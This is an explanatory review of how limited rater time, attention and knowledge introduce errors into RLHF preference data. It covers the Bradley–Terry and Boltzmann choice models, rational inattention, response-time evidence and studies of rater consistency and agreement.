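# Limited human judgement in feedback-based alignment of language models: how rater error arises, spreads through training and shifts model behaviour

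## What does training on human feedback assume about its raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After initial training on a very large body of text, a model can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore show people two or more answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like it. The people who compare the answers are called raters, or annotators or labelers in many papers.

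Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. About an hour of such judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with a team of about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Quick human judgements clearly contain a good deal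 of usable information, whatever their flaws.

### One comparison, from click to behaviour

Suppose a user pastes in a ten-page lease and asks for a summary, and the model writes two. Summary A is a little stiff but correctly gives the tenant's notice period as three months. Summary B reads more smoothly but gives it as one month. A rater sees the lease and both summaries and picks one.

A rater's choice between two answers becomes a row in a dataset, containing the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers often collect many rows at once. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A rater who misjudges one of the nine answers can get up to eight of those pairs wrong.

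Developers next train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. They usually build it from the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a number, and train it until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. They need a reward model because the next stage requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

In that last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh requests. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point. In symbols, training maximises

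average reward − (1/λ) × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The optimisation strength λ sets how hard training pushes towards high reward; many papers instead write the weight of the penalty as β, which equals 1/λ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having a penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

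### Turning choices into scores

The step from clicks to scores rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, so the rater picks the better answer with probability 1/1.37, or about 73% of the time. With no gap the chance is 50%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The log odds of preferring A equal the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, because only the gap matters. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

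Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. If raters choose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting scores put A one unit above B. In practice, a pair may have only one label, and the reward model then pools evidence from similar answers, but the conversion is the same. This 73% is different from the rate at which raters agree with each other, which Ouyang and colleagues also found to be about 73%. That level of agreement requires more consistent choices, since two raters who each independently picked the better answer 73% of the time would agree on only 61% of pairs. If every pair had the same gap in scores, 73% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.6.

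Fitting this formula requires three assumptions about raters. The first is that their mistakes become rare as the difference in value between two answers grows. The second is that a given difference in value affects every rater equally, on every pair. The third is that only the value of the answers affects their choice, so order and layout do not matter. Christiano and colleagues doubted the first assumption. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people keep making slips however obvious the right choice is. Under that assumption, the chance of a correct choice never rises above 95%. Their correction still treats slips as equally likely on every comparison. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, standard pipelines do not separate more reliable feedback from less reliable feedback, so a label given after two minutes of checking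 counts as much as one given after a glance.

In the lease example, if half the raters look up the notice period and choose A, while the other half do not and choose B, the formula assigns the two summaries the same reward, although a tenant who relied on B could lose two months' rent. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a theoretical paper on raters with limited attention, Xing (2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Bradley–Terry fitting gives both kinds of pair the same small reward gap.

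Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones than they were under the starting model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards, so it makes the same assumptions about raters.

### Where human preferences still enter in 2026

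Developers can now train models on signals other than human ratings. In mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically, by comparing the final result with a known answer or running a test, and reward the model for passing. They also use language models to compare answers, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as much cheaper than human rating and about as good or better on benchmarks in early studies. In one version, constitutional AI, a model judges answers against principles that people have written down.

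Developers still fall back on human preferences where no answer is simply correct. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the examples of choosing between two poems and judging which explanation is clearer. Developers buy such data from specialist vendors. According to the lecture, a typical contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches. Developers also collect preferences from users of their products, through side-by-side tests and thumbs-up buttons. Testing models on human preferences has itself become a business. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

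Replacing human raters with model judges may not remove the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that a distortion in a judging model's responses can enter the labels it produces and pass to the next model, even with no human rater involved. The source of the distortion is then much harder to trace.

### Good enough, and wrong in which direction?

Economists long modelled choice with an idealised person who has complete information, foresees every consequence and can calculate the best option. Herbert Simon thought this useless as a description of people. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* he called human rationality "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to that ideal and proposed to study choice under the limits people face. He called this bounded rationality. Chess was one of his examples. An exhaustive search for the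 best move would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

Simon suggested that people instead satisfice, which means they go through the options until one meets a threshold, their aspiration level, and take it. Drivers looking for a parking space behave roughly like this. A rater comparing two answers has no long list to search, but can save effort on checking. The rater may decide that "B is better written" is a good enough reason to choose B, and move on. That need not be laziness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that reasoning which looks poor may look sensible once the time and effort involved are counted, and a rater with sixty pairs to get through has good grounds for not rereading a ten-page lease. However, the rater has to do the checking, while somebody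 else bears the consequences of a mistake.

The effect of such mistakes depends on whether they lean in the same direction. The 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is built on the distinction between bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

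Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and raters give it 7 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The bias is 1, the noise is 2, and the mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging the scores of 100 independent raters shrinks the noise term from 4 to 0.04 but leaves the bias term at 1, so adding more raters would hardly reduce the error further.

Psychologists also use "bias" for a mental habit that causes errors in judgement, and Kahneman uses the word in both senses. A preference for confident prose is a bias in the psychological sense, but it is a statistical bias only if it shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction. Preferences that differ from rater to rater show up as noise.

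Noise is easier to measure than bias because nobody needs to know the right answer. Researchers can give several people the same case and measure how much their answers differ. When Kahneman and his co-authors did this with insurance underwriters, executives expected differences of about 10%, but the measured figure was 55%. Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare with, so agreement between raters can't rule it out. Raters who are all misled by the smoother summary of the lease will agree perfectly. Tests of reward models can have the same problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* observes that developers usually evaluate a reward model by how well it predicts labels held out of training, and that if those labels come from the same raters, the test will not reveal an error they all share.

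### What would the rater have chosen?

A label is mistaken if it differs from the rater's considered preference, which is what the rater would choose by the intended standard with ample time, attention and information. Xing calls the numerical form of this preference deliberative reward. In the lease example, the considered preference is almost certainly for summary A.

What counts as an error "by the intended standard" depends on the rater's job, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for; they may supply evidence, about a fact or about what a community thinks; or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to settle how a model should behave. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned their model to the stated preferences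 of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. A rater who departs from the developers' view of harm has made an error if the job is to extend that view, but may not have if the job is to represent the public. Some disagreement among raters is therefore not noise.

Even with the standard settled, considered preferences are hard to observe. A dataset records the choice a rater made, not the one the same rater would have made with an hour to think. Giving raters the hour would probably produce a better measurement, but extra thought does not always bring people closer to what they want. Kahneman mentions a study of people choosing posters, in which analysing at length their reasons for liking one did not seem to help. Raters may also have no settled view on some questions, a possibility that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take seriously in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.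 They accept that the usual picture works tolerably well where raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions.

Rater error is easiest to establish where someone can check the facts, such as the notice period in a lease. On matters of taste or contested values, researchers have to rely on slower judgements, expert judgements or repeated questions, all of which are only approximations.

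### The claim to test

The concern is that limited judgement affects model behaviour in three steps. First, limits of time, attention and information cause raters to depart from their considered preferences. Those departures then enter the learned reward. Finally, optimising for the distorted reward produces a systematic deviation, which is a repeated difference, in one direction, between what the trained model does and what raters would endorse on reflection.

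Any step from limited rater judgement to changed model behaviour could fail. Raters might err mainly because their instructions are vague, or they might not be erring at all but applying different values. Their errors might be mostly noise, which largely cancels when a reward model learns from many labels. The penalty for moving away from the starting model might keep the policy so close to it that a small distortion in the reward has little effect. The behaviour might also have been present before any rater saw an answer. For example, a model that writes fluent but wrong summaries could have learned to do so from its original training text.

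Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the whole process. An experiment showing that hurried raters miss factual errors doesn't show what a reward model would learn from their labels. In the cleanest test, researchers would give two similar groups of raters the same answers and instructions but allow one group far more time, then train a separate model on each set of labels and compare how the two models behave.

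## How do limited time and attention change a rater's choice?

A rater who has a minute to compare two long answers will sometimes pick the worse one. How often this happens, and on which pairs, depends on what the rater has the time and attention to check. Researchers have two main formal accounts of such choices. The Boltzmann rule uses one number for how reliably a person picks the better option. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, assumes that people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort it takes, so reliability can vary between pairs of answers.

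### One number for reliability

Under the Boltzmann rule, each option has a weight of e^(β × reward), and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With two answers this reduces to

log odds of choosing A = β × (r(A) − r(B))

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a multiplier β, the rationality parameter. When A is better by 2, halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of picking it from 88% to 73%. At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin, and as β grows the mistakes disappear.

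Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann rule from Simon's idea of satisficing. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. A perfect judge always picks the answer worth 2. A satisficing person, in their version, falls short of the best by some average amount, say 0.42. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The person might pick the best answer 79% of the time and the worst 21%, or the best 58% of the time and the middle one 42%. Jeon and colleagues choose among these patterns using the principle of maximum entropy, which means taking the most spread-out probabilities that fit the known shortfall. This adds no assumption about which mistakes the person tends to make. It gives the Boltzmann rule, here with β equal to 1, and the person picks the three answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller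 β.

The derivation justifies a modeller's choice of formula more than it describes how a rater thinks. It keeps only the average result of Simon's search for a good-enough option. When there are just two answers, a given shortfall already determines the probability of choosing each one, so maximising entropy adds nothing.

The derivation also does not show that β stays the same across comparisons, so fixing it for all pairs is a separate assumption. A rater who loses 0.24 on average on a pair with a gap of 2 chooses wrongly 12% of the time, which implies a β of 1. The same average loss on a pair with a gap of 1 means choosing wrongly 24% of the time, which implies a β of about 1.15.

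Researchers still treat β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, as fixed, mostly for convenience. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a rule-of-thumb value. In their small study, seven people compared routes through a grid almost perfectly. When the same people had to steer a route themselves, with deliberately slippery controls, a β fitted to their behaviour worked better than the default, so reliability depended on the task as well as the person.

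Fitting β has limits too. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, a fitted β did no better than the default. A single β can reflect how often someone errs, but not whether their errors lean in one direction. Researchers have also tried varying β by annotator or by type of feedback but, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* notes, not by the answers being compared. Variation between answers probably matters most for raters, because the same careful person can spot a garbled sentence at once and miss a wrong notice period on page nine of a lease.

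### Paying to find out

Rational inattention goes back to the economist Christopher Sims. A rater begins without knowing which answer is better and can look for evidence, but looking is costly. The theory measures the cost by how closely the final choice depends on the facts. A rater who would make the same choice whatever the facts were has used no information and pays nothing. The rater then maximises

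expected value of the choice − κ × information used

where κ is the price of information.

A simple case shows where the log odds come from. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that choosing correctly is worth Δ. Raising the chance p of a correct choice by one percentage point gains 0.01 × Δ. The information needed for that extra point costs about 0.01 × κ × ln(p / (1 − p)), which is nothing at p = 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. A sensible rater stops checking when the two are equal, at

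ln(p / (1 − p)) = Δ / κ

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β = 1/κ. For a gap of 2, a rater chooses correctly 88% of the time when κ = 1 and 62% of the time when κ = 4. This makes β the inverse of the effort needed to find out which response is better, and there is no reason for that effort to be the same for every pair.

Xing works with the general case, in which the rater may expect one answer to be better before looking. The log odds then have a second term:

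log odds = α + Δ / κ

Here α is how often the rater chooses each answer overall. It depends on the rater's expectations and on how difficult information is to get, and it can become surprisingly large. Suppose a rater has learned that the smoother of two summaries is better 60% of the time, and that the better summary is always worth 2 more than the other. At a difficulty of 1, the rater picks the smoother summary 63% of the time overall, and 19% of the time when it is the worse one. At a difficulty of 4, those figures rise to 91% and 86%. Once the difficulty reaches about 5, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the rater always picks the smoother summary.

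When information takes more effort to obtain, a rater may rely less on the real difference between two responses and more on habit. In this example, the habit of favouring the smoother response is reasonable because it is right more often than not, but it fails on pairs where the smoother response is worse.

Up to this point the formula is a derived result, given a cost of this form and an optimum at which the rater sometimes chooses each answer. (The rater who has stopped checking falls outside it.) Xing then writes the equation that the rest of the theory uses:

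log odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in considered preference, β is the attention multiplier for that particular pair, and η is the default, a pull towards one answer that does not depend on its value. This step is a modelling choice, and Xing says so, describing the equation as motivated by the theory "rather than derived from it". The default now includes the effects of order, format and eye-catching features, which the theory of costly information does not explain. Xing does identify one situation in which the equation holds exactly, with η equal to α: the facts are already settled, the rater does not know them, and the rater sometimes chooses each answer. The lease comes close, because the notice period is three months whatever the rater expects.

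The theory also assumes that raters gain from a correct choice in proportion to its value by the intended standard. A rater paid a flat fee per comparison gains much less, and in the formula a smaller personal stake has the same effect as making information harder to acquire. The theory further assumes that raters know roughly how likely they are to find something if they look, but someone who has never heard of a certain kind of error has no reason to spend time looking for it.

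### Two reasons for a 55–45 vote

Raters can split almost evenly even when one answer is much better, as the lease example suggested. The product βΔ in the equation can be small because the difference is small or because raters hardly see a large difference. The following two pairs have no default and produce the same vote.

| | Close pair | Hidden pair |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in value, Δ | 0.2 | 4 |
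| Attention multiplier, β | 1 | 0.05 |
| Log odds of choosing the better answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of votes for the better answer | 55% | 55% |
| Average loss per vote from wrong choices | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Share of votes if β rose to 1 | 55% | 98% |

Wrong choices are equally common in both columns, but the resulting loss is 20 times as large in the hidden pair. The last row suggests that the two pairs can be distinguished by giving raters more time, or pointing them to the relevant clause, and checking whether the vote changes. Collecting more votes under the same conditions will only confirm the 55%.

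Votes can hide a difference between two answers even when some or all raters notice it. If one rater in ten checks the lease and chooses correctly while the other nine choose at random, the better summary also gets 55% of the vote. A default, such as favouring the more attractive layout, can produce the same result. Suppose the real difference adds 2 to the log odds of choosing the better answer, but the worse answer's layout subtracts 1.8. Raters have noticed much of the difference, but the layout has cancelled most of its effect on their choices.

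These are illustrations, and researchers cannot determine β or Δ from an ordinary preference dataset. To measure them separately, they need comparisons where the true difference is known, and preferably a record of what raters did before choosing.

### What response times and eye movements add

The drift-diffusion model is psychologists' standard account of quick two-way choices, and it includes decision time. A running tally of noisy evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which represents the difference in value, and the person chooses when the tally reaches a threshold b on either side. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the log odds of choosing the better option in this model equal 2bv. A person in a hurry uses a lower threshold, which has the same effect as a lower β. With v = 1,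 halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average decision time by about 70% and the rate of correct choices from 88% to 73%.

Decision time can therefore distinguish cases with the same vote split. A small difference with a high threshold (v = 0.2, b = 1) and a large difference with a low threshold (v = 1, b = 0.2) both give the better answer 60% of the vote, but decisions take 25 times as long on average in the first case. A nearly even vote with fast decisions suggests that raters paid little attention.

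*The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) reports data that can be used to check this. Its 25 participants saw a tilted target line, then pairs of tilted lines, and chose the line in each pair whose tilt was closer to the target's. Each person made more than 1,300 choices over four days, with no time limit and a small payment for correct answers on randomly selected trials, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They chose correctly 86% of the time and took a little under two seconds on average.

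Xing reanalysed 31,854 of these choices. The true gap between the lines ranged from zero to three steps of five degrees each, which allowed a direct estimate of how strongly each person responded to it. One step added 0.45 to the log odds of a correct choice for the least sensitive person and 2.70, six times as much, for the most sensitive. With a one-step gap, the least sensitive person therefore chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Eyesight, effort and attention could all contribute to this difference, and β does not separate them.

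A single choice showed which line was closer but gave almost no information about how much closer. Xing puts that information at 0.0001 bits per choice, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still very little per choice, so anyone using them would have to pool many.

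People also tended to choose the line they looked at longer. At a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one line went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. Xing treats this as an example of a default. The correlation could arise because people look longer at what they are about to choose. However, Tavares and colleagues also manipulated gaze in an experiment with 20 other people. They showed one line slightly earlier and ended the display once a person had looked at it for at least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2 seconds. When the two lines were equally good, favouring the left one in this way raised its chance of being chosen by about 14 percentage points. Showing the line first may explain part of this increase, but the effect was larger when people had also looked at the line for longer.

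None of this evidence comes from rating text. The lines were fully visible, the participants had practised with feedback, and every question took a couple of seconds. In a long answer, the decisive difference may sit in one sentence, and reading time depends on length and difficulty as well as on how close the answers are. A slow response can rule out a careless glance, but it does not show that the answers are equally good, because a rater who reads both slowly but lacks the expertise to see the flaw will take about as long as one comparing two answers that really are equal.

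Most of the tests needed to settle how far this applies to language models have not been done. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, built a method for learning the strength of preferences from signals such as response time. Because some annotators are faster and some tasks are harder, the method compares signals only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own choices. However, they tested response times only in simulation and used agreement between annotators for their language-model experiment. Echenique and colleagues tested their own method on people choosing between earlier and later rewards, and note that standard alignment datasets do not yet record response times.

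### Does haste weaken judgement or tilt it?

Experiments generally find that people look at less information under time pressure. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, a research protocol, cites work by Wright in which people under significant pressure used fewer attributes of the options and relied more on negative ones. *Exploring Shopper's Browsing Behavior and Attention Level with an EEG Biosensor Cap* reports a finding by Payne and colleagues that moderate pressure makes people faster and slightly more selective, while heavy pressure leads them to skim. In the equation, less checking should lower β, but it is harder to predict whether η also grows.

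Judging whether news is true resembles rating answers more closely than judging tilted lines does. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 people judge 32 headlines each, half of them false, and gave about half the participants only six seconds per headline. The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. In the statistical analysis, the ability to tell true from false, which corresponds roughly to β, fell by about a fifth. The overall tendency to answer "true" or "false", which corresponds to η, leaned mildly towards "false" and did not detectably change. People under time pressure were still more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics or seemed familiar, although the effect of familiarity weakened slightly.

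The pressure was mild, since people in a pilot without a time limit typically took 6.9 seconds. Even so, the same default can do more harm when β falls. Suppose the default subtracts 1 from the log odds of choosing the better answer and the real difference adds 1.2. The better answer then gets 55% of the vote. If haste means the real difference adds only 0.8, the better answer gets 45%, so most raters choose the worse answer even though the default has not changed.

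In other settings, time pressure has had an uneven effect. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent 110 people news items on their phones for two weeks, some of which GPT-4 had altered to include false information. When people had only seven seconds to read an item, they rated the false ones 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while their ratings of true items did not reliably change. They had unlimited time to give the rating, so the effect came from limited reading time rather than a rushed answer. This looks more like a rater who accepts plausible text unless something stands out as wrong.

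Time pressure can also strengthen some existing biases and weaken others. In the 2026 eye-tracking study *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people under pressure searched less and responded more strongly to whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses. Adding a clearly inferior third option can make a similar but better one more attractive, but *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes experiments in which this effect shrank as people had less time. A plausible explanation is that people need time to compare the options before the third one can influence them, whereas wording affects them as soon as they read it. If so, hurried raters should rely most on cues they can notice quickly, such as length, layout and a confident tone.

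## What errors do raters make in practice, and in which direction?

The simplest check on a rater is to ask the same question twice. Like measuring agreement between raters, this can reveal noise but not a mistake that someone makes every time. Finding the direction of errors therefore requires other evidence, such as ratings of answers with known flaws.

### The same rater, asked again

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers they got. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 requests that a user might make to a model, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). PluriHarms therefore captures judgements of harm rather than preferences between answers. Neither dataset varied the time or attention raters had.

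Few items in either dataset are exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues converted the text into numerical vectors and searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 (where 1 is identical) in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were 15 or more points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

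Both figures probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and a person may reasonably score different answers differently. A broader count in the appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, presumably because it includes many different answers to the same question. In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other. In about 106 comparisons, raters scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as a careful rater should, yet the 240 "inconsistent" pairs appear to include these comparisons.

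The other three pairs are a better test, because the two requests in each pair mean the same thing but are worded differently. On these pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

These pairs also show why we can infer little about direction from inconsistency alone. On two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the swings cancelled out. On the reactor requests, a similar share of raters (24%) moved that far, but the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording pushed people in the same direction.

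### Opinions that people do not have

In 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM, the same person scored an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One rater saw a model on three occasions respond to "Hello" with a friendly offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no real view but has to enter something. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked about the same political issues months apart often gave close to random answers. Surveys that offer "I don't know" get very different results from those that do not, which suggests that many people answer only because someone asked.

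A rater with a constructed preference does care about the matter but works out a view on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued that people form many of their preferences this way, which would explain why a treatment appeals more when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about. Unlike a non-attitude, such a score still contains some information about what the rater values.

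Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and one to a real view that had not yet settled. The other four looked like confusion or careless reading, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. These shares depend heavily on how the researchers interpreted each case. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to be classed as non-attitudes. Someone who changes a greeting's score from 50 to 100 may also have only changed their idea of what the scale means. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases cannot show how often people rate consistently.

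A smaller study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), measured how consistently two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers by mixing in 80 hidden repeats. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of the repeats (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). Few labels switched to or from "annoying", and the first annotator's switches were nearly balanced, with three in one direction and four in the other. However, the second annotator called 5.6% of one group of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on other days. A change of standards like that affects every item in the batch, so anyone who has only one batch can mistake it for a stable preference.

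People seem steadier when they compare two concrete answers. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of model answers in ten Indian languages. They repeated a tenth of the comparisons with the answers in the opposite order, and more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Each verdict combined three people's votes, so individual raters were probably less consistent, but the order of the answers evidently had little effect on them.

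### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency has a direction. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio close to 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all requests.

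Raters with higher ratios, meaning less consistent judgements, gave lower harm scores on average (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements make the average rating more permissive.

The limits of the scale could produce some of this correlation. A rater whose scores average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but one whose scores average 90 can have at most 30. Dividing by each rater's overall variation removes only part of this effect.

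Suppose one rater scores ten requests 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. A stricter rater adds 30 points to each score but has to stop at 100. Both apply their standards with complete consistency. If the five most harmful requests form a theme, the first rater's ratio is 0.27 and the stricter rater's is 0.04, only because the stricter rater's scores are capped at 100. If the five mildest requests form a theme, the ratios are 0.27 and 0.48, so the stricter rater now looks less consistent. The cap could therefore explain the correlation if most of the themes contained serious requests. That is plausible, since harmless requests rarely fit a category of harm, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

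A bigger problem is that the ratio isn't based on repeated judgements of the same request. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, with most in between. A rater who reads closely and gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 80 to a dangerous one will have a high ratio. One who enters 90 whenever the word "self-harm" appears will have a low ratio and a high average. The correlation may simply mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than those who judge each request on its details. If so, the "inconsistent" raters might be the more careful ones. Testing the original claim would require the same people to score the same requests at least twice.

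Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure to report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Different small panels do reach different verdicts, but this dataset contains an unusual number of borderline requests, and removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts.

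### How often do raters agree?

Raters typically agree on about three quarters of comparisons between two answers. The InstructGPT team found about 73% agreement. In *TaP* (2025), raters who could also choose a tie agreed almost 80% of the time, against a comparison range of 60–75%. Watts and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, so random answers would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If their raters chose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often, 0.54 would mean that two raters agreed about 69% of the time.

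Comparing ordinary raters with experts gives similar figures. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), highly educated staff with repeated training in the task and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, so most disagreements were about whether one answer was better at all. Such disagreements are less worrying for training than reversed preferences, although they still make the size of the difference between answers less clear.

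Experts can be wrong too, so rater error is best measured on answers whose quality researchers have set in advance. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared such answers and picked the better one 66.9% of the time, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so the judgements were informative, but about one in three was wrong by the intended standard. Removing any single annotator moved the 66.9% figure by less than one percentage point, so a few careless people cannot explain the errors.

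Agreement gets much worse when crowd workers judge something subtle. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked 468 crowd workers to rate how well 900 model answers supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. Each worker's scores matched the average of the others' at an alpha of only 0.32 (alpha works much like kappa). The researchers thought limited knowledge or time might be to blame but tested neither. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 papers and matched the original human coders at an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models.

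Trained people with a well-defined question can do better. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how much models' answers soothed a distressed user and how much they helped the user see the situation differently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for helping the user see the situation differently. The sample was small, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.85.

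None of these studies varied raters' time or attention, so they do not show how much of the disagreement comes from haste. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between raters rather than error. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated raters tended to give lower scores. These effects were small. Personal characteristics and their combinations explained about 7% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for the content of the requests.

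### Confident answers get away with more

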